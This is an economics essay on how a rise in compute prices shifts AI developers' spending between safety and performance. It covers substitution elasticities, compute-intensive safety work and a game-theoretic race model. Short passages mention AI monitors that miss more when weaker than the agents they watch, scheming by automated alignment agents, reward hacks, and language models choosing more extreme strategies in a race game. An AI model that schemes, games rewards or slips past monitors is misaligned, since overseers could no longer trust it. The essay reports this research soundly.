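Angrist calls this the fundamental law of factor demand. In the 90/10 example it comes to −(0.1σ + 0.9η). With η = 2, compute use falls by 1.8 percent for each 1 percent rise in its price if σ is 0, and by 2.1 percent if σ is 3. An observer could therefore learn a good deal about η from this developer's compute purchases, but almost nothing about σ without also seeing how the mix of inputs changes.

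Demand for an input is more elastic when the input takes a larger share of cost, provided that η is greater than σ, a condition Angrist gives. A popular version of Marshall's third law leaves out this condition, and *Revisiting Marshall's Third Law* reports that Hicks and others showed that version is not quite correct. The cost share has a simpler effect on safety input, since a larger s(K) makes the response to a compute price rise larger, whether that response is an increase or a decrease. If σ is 0.5 and η is 2, a one percent rise in the compute price leads a developer with 90 percent of its costs in compute to cut safety input by 1.35 percent, and one with 50 percent in compute to cut it by 0.75 percent.

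Another of the laws concerns the supply of other inputs. So far, the developer could hire any number of safety staff at the same pay, which is doubtful for a small profession. Suppose instead that pay must rise by one percent to attract one percent more staff, and take σ = 3, η = 2 and the usual 90/10 split. Without this shortage, the developer would hire 0.9 percent more safety staff if the price of compute rose by one percent. With the shortage, it hires only 0.23 percent more and raises pay for all safety staff by 0.23 percent. Safety spending still rises, but half of the increase goes into higher pay.

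### Relaxing the assumptions

Constant returns fit serving customers better than developing models, because a developer trains a model once however many customers use it. Hamermesh warns about the related assumption that the best mix of inputs at given prices is the same at every scale. Large firms may find it easier to use methods that need a lot of capital. Scale might well matter for safety too, since testing a new model before release takes much the same work whether the model has one million users or ten million. But if danger grows faster than capability, a developer that builds weaker systems needs much less safety work.

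Let g be the percentage by which the developer cuts safety input when output falls by one percent. The markup may not be constant either, so let t be the percentage by which the developer raises its price when unit cost rises by one percent. As long as unit cost itself still does not depend on scale, the response to a small price rise becomes

% change in S = s(K) × (σ − g × t × η)

A developer that absorbs half of any cost increase (t = 0.5) and faces an η of 2 behaves like one with a fixed budget. If its safety team does the same work at any scale (g = 0), it never cuts safety input, just as if its output were fixed. With g = 2, the boundary is twice as high as before. Predicting whether safety input rises or falls therefore requires a rough idea of how the safety team's work changes with scale, as well as σ and η.

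### A third input

As the earlier example with engineers showed, when there is a third input, safety input can fall even if output stays constant. How the company's inputs depend on each other determines whether this happens.

Suppose a developer tests every model it trains, and a larger training run needs proportionally more testing. The developer then uses compute and safety testing in fixed proportions. It can also hire other staff to find more efficient training methods, which would let it use less of both.

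A single-level CES function rules this out. Powell and Rimmer (1998), in *The Nested Binary CES Composite Production Function*, describe another odd consequence in models of energy taxes. If output is fixed and energy becomes much more expensive, such a model predicts that labour and capital will increase by the same percentage. Economists jokingly called this the treadmill effect, as if workers would replace the missing energy with their legs. Powell and Rimmer's own function lets the three pairs of inputs have different elasticities, but none can be negative.

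The Japanese economist Kazuo Sato proposed a two-level function in 1967, and Henningsen and Henningsen (2011), in *Econometric Estimation of the "Constant Elasticity of Substitution" Function in R*, give the version for three inputs. In the notation used so far, compute and safety testing first combine into a bundle, N, and the bundle then combines with other staff, L:

N = [β K^a + (1 − β) S^a]^(1/a), where a = (σ(in) − 1)/σ(in)

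Y = A × [δ N^b + (1 − δ) L^b]^(1/b), where b = (σ(out) − 1)/σ(out)

Here σ(in) is the elasticity of substitution within the bundle, and σ(out) is the elasticity between the bundle and other staff. The weights β and δ lie between zero and one. With fixed proportions, σ(in) is zero and the scarcer of N's two inputs limits N.

The rule for a developer with adjustable scale also works inside the bundle, if one thinks of the rest of the company as the bundle's customer. Let the bundle make up 80 percent of cost, and let σ(out) be 1.5. When the bundle becomes one percent dearer and output has to stay the same, the company uses (1 − 0.8) × 1.5 = 0.3 percent less of it. The bundle therefore faces a demand elasticity of 0.3, while σ within the bundle is 0. Compute's share of the bundle's cost is s(K)/0.8, so

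% change in S = [s(K)/0.8] × (0 − 0.3) = −0.375 × s(K)

The Allen partial elasticity is this response divided by s(K), which is −0.375, or about −0.38. Compute and safety testing are complements in the strict sense. The general formula, with s(N) for the bundle's share of cost, is

Allen(K, S) = [σ(in) − (1 − s(N)) × σ(out)] / s(N)

It is negative whenever σ(in) is less than (1 − s(N)) × σ(out), so compute and testing need not be used in fixed proportions. In the example, it is negative for any σ(in) below 0.3.

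Suppose the developer spends 72 on compute, 8 on safety testing and 20 on other staff, and the price of compute again rises by 20 percent. At constant output, spending on safety testing falls to 7.6 and spending on other staff rises to 24.4. Spending on safety testing falls to 6.7 on a fixed budget of 100, and to 5.8 if scale adjusts with η = 2. With three inputs, the response of safety spending to the compute price when scale can change is s(K) × (Allen elasticity − η), so a negative Allen elasticity adds to the scale effect instead of offsetting it.

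The result depends on which inputs share a bundle. Suppose that safety staff and other staff form the bundle and compute stands outside it, perhaps because the two groups can do some of each other's work. The Allen elasticity between compute and safety staff is then σ(out), which is never negative. With the same spending and σ(out) = 1.5, the same price rise increases safety input by about 21 percent at constant output, whereas safety input fell by 5 percent with the other bundle. The choice of bundle may therefore determine the sign of the answer before the modeller enters any numbers.

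Henningsen and Henningsen write that theory does not determine the right bundle and that researchers should choose it on empirical grounds. Hamermesh objects to using bundles at all where researchers can test whether they fit. The amount of one input may affect how easily two others replace each other, which a two-level function rules out. The empirical grounds can also be weak. Henningsen and Henningsen could not reproduce any of the published estimates they checked of a two-level function for capital, labour and energy in seven industrial sectors, and the original author no longer had the programs. For AI developers, the choice has to rest mainly on how safety work is organised. Testing that accompanies each training run belongs with compute, while alignment research by people who could equally be doing capability research looks more like part of a staff bundle. A developer probably does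 both kinds of work, and could cut the first while expanding the second.

### Contracts and the passage of time

Economists usually define the short run as a period in which at least one input is fixed, and the long run as one in which the producer can adjust every input. Like σ, η tends to be smaller in the short run, because customers who have built their products on a model do not leave as soon as its price rises. Whether safety spending rises or falls when compute gets more expensive depends on the difference between σ and η, so the direction can reverse over time.

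Suppose the price of compute rises 20 percent, and that σ is 0.3 and η is 0.1 in the first months but 1.2 and 2 after three years. In the 90/10 example, safety input first rises by about 3 percent, then ends up about 12 percent below where it started, because substitution has become four times as easy but demand has become twenty times as elastic. These numbers are invented, and other numbers would give the opposite pattern. A safety team with a fixed allocation for the year has an η of one straight away. If σ is 0.3, the team shrinks by about 11 percent, and it may grow again later if the company finds ways of working with less compute and investors provide more money.

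If a developer has a multi-year compute contract, its response to a price rise depends on whether it can do anything else with the compute. Suppose it has a budget of 100 and a contract for 90 units of compute at a price of 1, and the market price then rises to 1.2. If it has to pay for all 90 units and has no other use for them, it keeps using 90 units of compute and 10 of safety input until the contract ends.

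But if the developer can rent spare compute to others at the market price, or sell more to its own customers, its 90 contracted units are now worth 108. It then has the equivalent of 118 to spend, which is exactly enough for the old mix, so it never has to cut safety input. It buys 10 units of safety input if σ is 0, 10.9 if σ is 0.5, 11.8 if σ is 1, and 13.9 if σ is 2. These amounts are almost the same as with a fixed output target. When the contract ends, the developer loses the gain of 18 and is in the ordinary fixed-budget case. With σ = 0.5, its safety input rises from 10 to 10.9 during the contract and then falls to 9.2. A researcher who collected data only during the contract would conclude that higher compute prices increase safety input.

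Anthropic's large compute commitments could protect it in this way for years, provided that they fix prices as well as quantities. A developer that rents compute by the month has no such protection, so two developers with the same technology and customers could respond to the same price rise in opposite directions while only one of them has such a contract. The protection matters less for a company that maximises profit and can freely change its scale. It treats the gain on its contract as money for its owners, and decides how much compute to use based on what it could sell each unit for elsewhere.

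Staff numbers may adjust sooner than compute. Hamermesh found that employers mostly do not take very long to adapt their demand for labour to new conditions, while people's decisions about whether to train for an occupation respond more slowly. If that is true of safety researchers, a developer that wants fewer of them can act within months, but one that wants more has to wait for people to learn the work or hire them from rivals at higher pay. Compute is slower to change when a developer builds its own data centres. Yango assumes that rapid changes in AI investment waste part of the money, and that the loss grows with the square of the change. At the model's baseline value, AI investment that grows 20 percentage points faster or slower than its trend loses about 6 percent of its value, so firms spread the adjustment over several periods.

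## What changes when safety work itself uses compute?

When safety work uses compute, a higher compute price makes both safety and performance more expensive. Whether a developer then shifts its spending toward safety or toward performance depends on σ and on which cost rises more. The calculations so far assumed that all safety input was staff, which is unrealistic for a developer that monitors its customers with classifiers or has AI agents run safety experiments.

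### Two activities, each made with people and compute

Suppose a developer uses people and compute for both safety work and performance work. The compute intensity of an activity, κ, is the share of its cost that goes to compute, written κ_s for safety work and κ_p for performance work. Both activities have constant returns to scale, and the developer takes wages and the price of compute as given.

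*The Structure of Simple General Equilibrium Models* (Jones, 1965) analyses an economy with the same structure, in which producers of food and of manufactured goods both use labour and land. Its result for unit costs implies that a one percent rise in the price of compute raises the cost of a unit of safety work by κ_s percent and the cost of a unit of performance work by κ_p percent. The developer will also replace some compute with people in each activity, but this hardly reduces the cost increase if the price rise is small, because moving a few dollars from one input to the other saves almost nothing at the cheapest mix.

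The developer then decides how much of each activity it wants. From here on, σ is the elasticity of substitution between safety and performance in the developer's objective. It measures how readily the developer accepts more of one in place of the other. When compute becomes more expensive, the ratio of safety work to performance work changes by

σ × (κ_p − κ_s) × (% rise in compute price)

Spending is the amount of work times its unit cost, and the unit cost of safety relative to performance changes by (κ_s − κ_p) times the price rise. Adding the two gives

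% change in (safety spending / performance spending) = (σ − 1) × (κ_p − κ_s) × (% rise in compute price)

If performance uses only compute and safety uses only staff, κ_p is one and κ_s is zero, and the result is the same as in the earlier model.

The elasticity between compute and people differs from σ. It describes how easily researchers can do a given job with fewer chips, whereas σ now describes how willing the developer and its customers are to trade capability for safety. A developer might find it easy to replace chips with staff but refuse to release a weaker system, however safe it is. In the earlier model, the two elasticities were the same number because each activity had only one input.

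### A 20 percent price rise

Let κ_p be 0.7 and κ_s be 0.3, and let the price of compute rise by 20 percent. The formula gives a 4 percent fall in the spending ratio if σ is 0.5 and an 8 percent rise if σ is 2. These are approximations, because the formula is exact only for very small changes. An exact answer requires a production function for each activity. Acemoglu and Guerrieri (2006), in *Capital Deepening and Non-Balanced Economic Growth*, use a CES function between two sectors and a Cobb-Douglas function within each. With that form, the spending ratio changes by the factor

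1.2^((σ − 1) × 0.4)

which is a fall of 3.6 percent at σ = 0.5 and a rise of 7.6 percent at σ = 2 (7.3 percent in logarithmic terms). The elasticity between compute and people hardly matters here. Setting it to 0 or 2 within both activities, instead of the Cobb-Douglas value of 1, changes these results by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The table shows the change in the ratio of safety spending to performance spending for other values of κ_s, with κ_p still at 0.7.

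| Compute intensity of safety work (κ_s) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (staff only) | −6.2% | 0 | +13.6% |
| 0.3 | −3.6% | 0 | +7.6% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +1.8% | 0 | −3.6% |

When both activities are equally compute-intensive, a higher compute price raises their costs by the same percentage, so the developer has no reason to change the mix, whatever σ is. In Gan's model, for example, capability research and safety research both run on compute alone, so a higher price would not favour either. When safety is the more compute-intensive activity, the direction reverses, and a developer with a high σ moves money away from safety because it has become relatively expensive.

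The spending ratio can also move in the opposite direction from the ratio of safety work to performance work. With κ_s at 0.3 and σ at 0.5, the developer spends 3.6 percent less on safety per dollar of performance spending, yet does 3.7 percent more safety work per unit of performance work. Acemoglu and Guerrieri describe a similar divergence in the United States between 1947 and 2004, when capital was becoming more plentiful relative to labour. Real output grew faster in capital-intensive sectors, while employment grew faster in the others. Their model reproduces this pattern when the elasticity between the two sectors' products is below one.

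Neither ratio shows whether the developer does more safety work in total. As before, let s(K) be compute's share of the developer's total cost and η the demand elasticity. For a one percent rise in the compute price,

% change in safety work = s(K) × (σ − η) − κ_s × σ

The first term is the earlier result for safety staff. The second, which is new, reflects the higher cost of safety work itself and is never positive.

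Suppose the developer spends 90 on performance and 10 on safety, so that s(K) is 0.66, and has a fixed budget (η of one). A rise in compute prices now increases safety work only if σ is above about 1.8, compared with 1 when safety used only staff. If σ is 1.5, the 20 percent price rise leads the developer to spend 3 percent more on safety but get 2 percent less safety work. Even with a fixed output target (η of zero), the developer cuts safety work if κ_s is greater than s(K).

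### How much compute each kind of safety work needs

Published data do not show κ_s or κ_p for any leading developer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the split of research spending among people, data, experiments and running models as one of the biggest unknowns about AI companies. Any ranking of safety work by compute intensity must therefore rely mostly on how people do the work.

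Evaluations, which test what a system can do and how it behaves, differ in how much compute they need. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. Most of the cost of such an assessment is presumably skilled people's time. Testing whether a model can finish a long task needs more compute, because the model has to attempt the task, usually many times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Stronger models therefore require longer test runs, which use more compute, and harder tasks, which someone has to write. Some of this compute does not appear in the evaluator's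 accounts, because AI companies give METR tokens (units of model use) for its evaluations and other work (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. Much of their work involves running an existing model, recording its internal activity and studying the results, which probably takes less compute per researcher than training new models. But some methods train a second network on large amounts of recorded activity, and applying them to the largest models could make compute the main cost. Interpretability research is therefore likely to be moderately compute-intensive on average, and more so for a developer that wants to analyse every model it releases.

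Searching for a safety training method can be much less compute-intensive than applying it to a finished product. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used small models and allowed each proposed method about 30 minutes of training on one H200 chip. They gave human researchers up to eight hours to develop an idea and paid them $150 an hour, so one idea could cost $1,200 in pay. At a hypothetical chip price of $4 an hour, the training run would cost $2, less than one percent of the total. Training a frontier model with the chosen method takes far more compute but not necessarily many more people.

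### Monitoring grows with use

Monitoring deployed systems is probably the most compute-intensive established kind of safety work. People design the monitor, but a model then has to read each conversation or agent action it checks. A developer that serves twice as many requests has about twice as much to check, while its design team can stay the same size.

This makes monitoring a complement to the compute that serves customers. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute to serve customers and 21 units to monitor them. The price of compute rises by 20 percent, the developer passes on the whole increase, and η is 2. Use falls by 31 percent, so the developer needs about 69 units for customers and 15 for monitoring, and its spending on monitoring falls by a sixth. Even if the monitors ran on free chips, the developer would monitor less, because there would be fewer requests to check.

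The ratio of 21 to 100 comes from the illustrative figures in Dean and Larsen's proposal. When they move compute away from capability research, customers' share rises from 19 to 51 percent and the safeguard classifiers' share from 4 to 11 percent, which leaves the ratio almost unchanged. Non-capabilities research also rises from 4 to 11 percent, so they seem to have scaled up all these uses by the same factor. The figures therefore illustrate proportional monitoring but are not evidence for it.

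Spending less on monitoring doesn't necessarily make safety worse. In the example, the developer still checks every request, and fewer requests probably mean fewer attempts at misuse. Safety would get worse if the developer saved money by checking only a sample of requests or by using a weaker monitor. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model reviewed another's actions and flagged any that served a task other than the assigned one. The monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. If that holds generally, monitoring more capable agents will take more compute per action, and the cheapest monitors will miss more.

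Other safeguards may also need more compute as use of a model grows. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists an OpenAI paper on letting a model use more compute during inference so that attacks are less likely to succeed. A developer that relies on this method uses extra compute for safety on every request.

### Is safety work becoming more compute-intensive?

AI agents can now do some safety research that people used to do, which shifts spending from pay to compute. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an early case, in which the task was to train a strong model using a weaker model as its teacher, without losing the strong model's extra ability. Two researchers spent seven days on it and recovered 23 percent of the performance gap. Agents then worked for a total of 800 hours and reached 97 percent, at a cost of about $18,000 in tokens and model training. At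 $150 an hour, two people working seven eight-hour days would cost $16,800. The two efforts would have cost roughly the same, but the researchers' cost would be mainly pay, while the agents' would be almost entirely compute.

Chen and colleagues estimate that one of their agents costs about $4 an hour to run. Teams of five agents looked for training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Humans had proposed ideas for seven of these, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents working that long cost about $128, plus chip time for the training runs. The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But compute would have to become almost 38 times as expensive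 before an agent's hour cost as much as a researcher's, so a 20 percent price rise would hardly lead a developer to give such work back to people.

Automation can raise κ_s considerably. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on safety, $3 million of it on compute, and then moves half of the $7 million for staff to agents. κ_s rises from 0.3 to 0.65. If κ_p is still 0.7 and σ is 2, a 20 percent rise in the compute price increases the ratio of safety spending to performance spending by only 0.9 percent, down from 7.6 percent before the move. Moving another $1 million to agents would make safety the more compute-intensive activity, and the same price rise would then lower the ratio.

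The developer could also keep the savings. If agents did the same safety work for a tenth of the former cost, κ_s would rise only to about 0.49, and total safety spending would fall to $6.85 million. Agents could also reduce the compute needed for safety training if developers adopted the methods they find. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, agents closed 65 percent of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 within 60 hours, compared with 72 percent for the released version. The winning method used just over 2,000 training examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

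How far κ_s rises depends on how much safety work agents can take over. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues that agents can do substantial technical work on evaluations and monitoring before they can help much with threat modelling (working out how a system might cause harm). *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes empirical research, whose results people are good at checking, from conceptual research, which they can check by little except thinking about it. Chen and colleagues used benchmarks, which makes their tasks clearly empirical.

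Errors are the main reason not to automate the rest quickly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a programme in which people work with each generation of agents to research how to align the next. This research produces an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). People delegate more of the research with each generation, so an unnoticed mistake can affect the estimate on which the next step depends. Someone also has to inspect the agents' work, and *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* calls for better tools for this. If inspection takes a lot of staff time, it offsets part of the shift towards compute.

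The evidence conflicts on whether agents still need people's ideas. Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from an experienced researcher's idea. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that humans still play a pivotal role in creating benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas. The results may differ because the tasks do. Agents can search for a high score once a benchmark exists, but deciding what to measure is less well defined. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that current agents could not reliably locate reward hacks, where a system earns a high score without doing what the designers wanted.

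If people remain necessary for such decisions, κ_s could eventually fall again. The compute share rises when agents take over tasks from people. But when agents then become cheaper at tasks they already do, and their work can't replace human judgement, people account for a growing share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same possibility for AI research in general, where a shortage of human labour could hold up progress if agents can do only some of the work.

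The effect of a compute price rise depends on the gap between κ_p and κ_s, and automation is changing performance work as well as safety work. According to Chan and Huamani, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. EconoTimes puts AI-driven research at about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026, but that figure does not show how much staff time AI agents replaced, or in which activity. If κ_p rose to 0.9 and κ_s to 0.65, the gap would be 0.25, and with σ at 2 the 20 percent price rise would increase the spending ratio by 4.7 percent. κ_s is probably rising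 for work with clear benchmarks, but the available data cannot show whether it is catching up with κ_p.

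## What changes when developers compete?

A rise in the price of compute usually reaches a developer's rivals too. If everyone has to build weaker systems, each developer can slow down without falling behind, but if only one of them pays more, it may cut safety work to keep up. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, which covers both cases, whether safety spending rises or falls depends on how quickly safety gets harder as systems get stronger, not on the elasticity of substitution.

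### The model

Each of n developers buys compute at a price r and divides it into X_s for safety and X_p for performance. They all choose at the same time. A developer's performance, p, is

p = B × X_p^β

and its safety, s, is

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. One percent more performance compute raises performance by β percent, and one percent more safety compute raises safety by α percent. These symbols are the paper's and are unrelated to the weights in the CES function. The safety-performance exponent, θ, is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by one percent and safety compute stays the same. Safety is measured in odds, so s = 4 means that the developer is four times as likely to avoid causing a disaster as to cause one, which is an 80 percent chance of avoiding it.

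The developers compete for a prize worth 1. Developer i wins it with probability

q_i = p_i / (p_1 + … + p_n)

A disaster destroys the prize and also costs every developer an amount d, whoever caused it. If P is the probability that no disaster occurs, a developer's expected payoff is

P × q − (1 − P) × d − r × (X_s + X_p)

P has two versions. In the main one, each developer can cause a disaster independently, so P is the product of all the developers' probabilities of avoiding one. This version suits systems that are dangerous while still in the laboratory. In the other, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a developer's safety matters to the extent that the developer is likely to win. This suits systems that become dangerous only when one of them is in use everywhere.

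Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with algebra, so they used a program that starts from a guess and computes each developer's best response to the others. It repeats this until it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no developer would gain by changing its own choice. They tested each claim at a finite number of parameter values and describe the claims as "not strict mathematical results".

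### One price for everyone

Their first claim is that when identical developers all pay the same price, a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose a developer doubles both kinds of compute. Its odds of safety are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is zero, the odds rise by 41 percent. If θ is 1.5, they fall by 16 percent, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety compute removes. A price rise makes developers buy less of both, so it has roughly the reverse effect.

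Safety and performance use the same compute, so when its price rises, both become more expensive by the same percentage and there is no substitution effect here. The price affects safety only through returns to scale, meaning how safety changes when a developer does less of everything.

The mix can still change, because a developer's interest in further safety depends on how safe it already is. Jensen and colleagues do not derive how, but it follows from the conditions for a best response. Take the version with independent risks, and let h = 1/(1 + s) be a developer's own probability of causing a disaster. One percent more safety compute raises P by α × h percent. What the developer protects is its expected prize plus the disaster cost it avoids, q + d. It buys safety compute until the last percent costs as much as it brings in:

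r × X_s = α × h × P × (q + d)

One percent more performance compute improves its chance of winning but also makes its system more dangerous:

r × X_p = β × P × [q × (1 − q) − θ × h × (q + d)]

Dividing the second equation by the first, and setting q to 1/n because the developers are identical, gives

X_p/X_s = (β/α) × [k × (1 + s) − θ], where k = (1 − 1/n)/(1 + n × d)

The right-hand side rises with s. When the price of compute changes, these developers' safety and the share of their compute they spend on it must therefore move in opposite directions. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the same formula holds with k = (1 − 1/n)/(1 + d).

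The equations also confirm the boundary in the first claim. Combining them with the two production functions gives

s × (X_p/X_s)^(θβ) = (A/B^θ) × X_s^(α − θβ)

If θ equals α/β, the last exponent is zero, so the odds of safety don't depend on the amount of compute and are the same at every price.

### When the share and the outcome disagree

The table applies these equations to two identical developers with independent risks, B = 1, α = β = 0.5 and d = 1. In the first pair of rows, A is 10 and performance does not make safety harder. In the second pair, A is 5 and θ is 1.5, above the boundary of 1.

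| θ | Price | Safety compute | Performance compute | Safety share | Each developer's odds of safety | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.133 | 54.5% | 4.0 | 64% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.088 | 0.058 | 60.2% | 3.0 | 56% |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.0163 | 0.0163 | 50% | 14 | 87% |
| 1.5 | 16.8 | 0.0022 | 0.0033 | 40% | 17 | 89% |

When θ is zero and the price doubles, a developer's safety share rises from 54.5 to 60.2 percent, and it spends 10 percent more on safety. But that money buys 45 percent less safety compute, and the chance of no disaster falls from 64 to 56 percent, so the larger safety budget does not indicate greater safety.

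The second pair of rows shows the opposite. The price rises about sixfold, the safety share falls from 50 to 40 percent, and safety compute falls by 86 percent. Yet the outcome improves, because performance compute falls by 80 percent and weaker systems are much easier to make safe. The improvement is two percentage points, which is small for such a large price rise.

In the first case, total spending hardly changes when the price of compute doubles. These developers behave almost like the developer with a fixed budget discussed earlier, even though their own budgets aren't fixed. They are competing for a prize of fixed size, and its value limits how much they will spend to win it.

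The level of these shares depends on what developers stand to lose. If they lost nothing in a disaster except the prize (d = 0), the safety share at odds of 4 to 1 would be 29 percent instead of 54.5 percent. If only the winner could cause a disaster, the share at the same odds would be 44 percent, because a developer's own failures would matter to it only if it won.

### When one developer's price changes

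A government or cloud provider can also change the price of compute for a single developer, as cloud companies already do when they give partners discounts. Jensen and colleagues claim that if developers lose something in a disaster, a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a safe outcome arbitrarily likely. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that it no longer has to worry about winning and can use its cheap compute for safety.

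But the subsidy may have to be enormous. In the example with θ = 1.5, the chance of no disaster is 87.1 percent before any subsidy. The following results come from solving the model's equations when one developer is subsidized and the other still pays 2.7.

| Price for the favoured developer | Its chance of winning | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Same as its rival's | 50% | 87.1% |
| Half | 57% | 86.9% |
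| One tenth | 70% | 87.6% |
| One hundredth | 83% | 90.3% |

Halving the price of compute for one developer slightly raises the risk of disaster. That developer increases its safety share to about 55 percent, but it also builds a stronger system, and its odds of safety fall from 14 to 13.7. Its rival, now behind, moves a little compute from safety to performance. Only a much larger subsidy discourages the rival enough to reverse this, and even a 99 percent discount raises the chance of no disaster by just three percentage points.

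The claim also has an exception that the paper does not mention. If θ is zero and risks are independent, the losing developer stays dangerous however far behind it falls, because building a weaker system does not reduce the risk. It still pays the full price for safety compute, which limits how much it buys. In the example with a price of 0.6, the chance of no disaster approaches 79 percent rather than 100 percent as the rival's compute becomes free.

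Most real subsidies are moderate, so it matters who gets them. Jensen and colleagues compared subsidies that halve the price of compute for one of two developers, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same compute. When θ is high, subsidising the more productive developer is better than subsidising its rival, because a wider lead reduces the pressure on the developer most likely to win. When θ is low and risks are independent, it is better to subsidise the weaker developer. Both are then willing to invest in safety, and widening the gap would push the weaker one to cut corners. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive developer is better whenever θ is above −1. That range includes every case in which performance makes safety harder and some in which it makes safety easier. At the highest values of θ that they show, giving no subsidy was best.

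Subsidising the developer that cares most about safety is not always best. Suppose one developer believes that safety is hard to achieve and the other believes it is easy. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more worried developer is better when the two disagree strongly enough, but can be worse when they disagree moderately. If their risks are independent, even strong disagreement does not guarantee that subsidising the more worried developer is better. If the developers differ instead in how much they would lose in a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the one with less to lose, because that developer sacrifices safety when it falls behind, while the more cautious one mostly does not.

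These results assume that developers value safety only as a way to keep the prize and avoid the disaster cost. A developer that valued safety for its own sake would behave differently. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* concludes that changing prices alone does not look especially promising and that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

### Export controls as a selective price rise

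Export controls on advanced chips are the closest real example of a price increase aimed at particular developers. American controls restrict which chips Chinese developers can buy, leaving them with smuggled, weaker or domestic chips, which all cost more for the same computing power. The controls limit quantities rather than prices, but this makes little difference in the model, because a developer that can buy only a certain amount of compute divides it the same way as one that chose that amount because of a high price.

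In the two examples, doubling the price for only one developer has a smaller effect than doubling it for both, but in the same direction. With θ = 0, the chance of no disaster falls from 64 to 60 percent. With θ = 1.5, it rises from 87.1 to 87.7 percent. So one can't use the model to judge whether export controls are good for safety without already having a view about θ.

It is also unclear how much the controls raise the effective price. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) acknowledges that they encourage smuggling, domestic chip production and research into methods that need less compute, but adds that most assessments find relatively little smuggling and put Chinese self-sufficiency years if not decades away. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article arguing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress, because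 engineers must learn to use limited compute more efficiently.

If the Brookings argument is right, it matters which kind of work the efficiency gains help. Methods that get more performance out of each chip raise B. If they do nothing for safety work, A stays the same, and a restricted developer could have nearly as strong systems as before but much less compute for making them safe. Methods that help both kinds of work would offset part of the price rise. This evidence is all about chips and capabilities, so it doesn't show whether restricted developers cut safety work by more or less than their other work.

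### Do people who fall behind take more risks?

Moderate subsidies do harm partly because the developer that falls behind cuts corners on safety. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this behaviour in an online game (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each player ran a company in a technology race. In every round, players chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps.

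In each round, two players who both chose Safe earned 1 unit each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

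These rules give a large reward for a small lead. If the race lasts nine rounds and the other player always chooses Safe, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins outright. Even with the 90 percent maximum, that player has only a 10 percent chance of a setback and earns an expected 99 units.

The researchers had registered two hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. Players did not choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gamble, did not predict their choices. After seeing the first results, the researchers added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time in the 10 percent group, 55.8 percent in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent group.

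The finding about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis. Its most robust result is that players copied unsafe behaviour. Among those who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 80 to 90 percent higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The effect of position in the race is much less certain. After both players chose Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. That estimate is statistically significant only if the analysis controls for the player's first choice (p = 0.048, compared with p = 0.113 without that control).

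The estimate also changes sign for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. Among them, those *ahead* were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. This may be because habitually unsafe players both get ahead and keep choosing Unsafe. So the experiment gives more support to the idea that one developer's risk-taking spreads to its rivals than to the claim in its title. A setback in the experiment also hurts only the player who took the risks, whereas the danger in the model by Jensen and colleagues is shared.

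*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has language models play the same game and finds that they follow more extreme strategies than people do. This could matter if developers let AI systems make such decisions, but it is not evidence about how the managers of AI companies behave.

### Races that unfold over time

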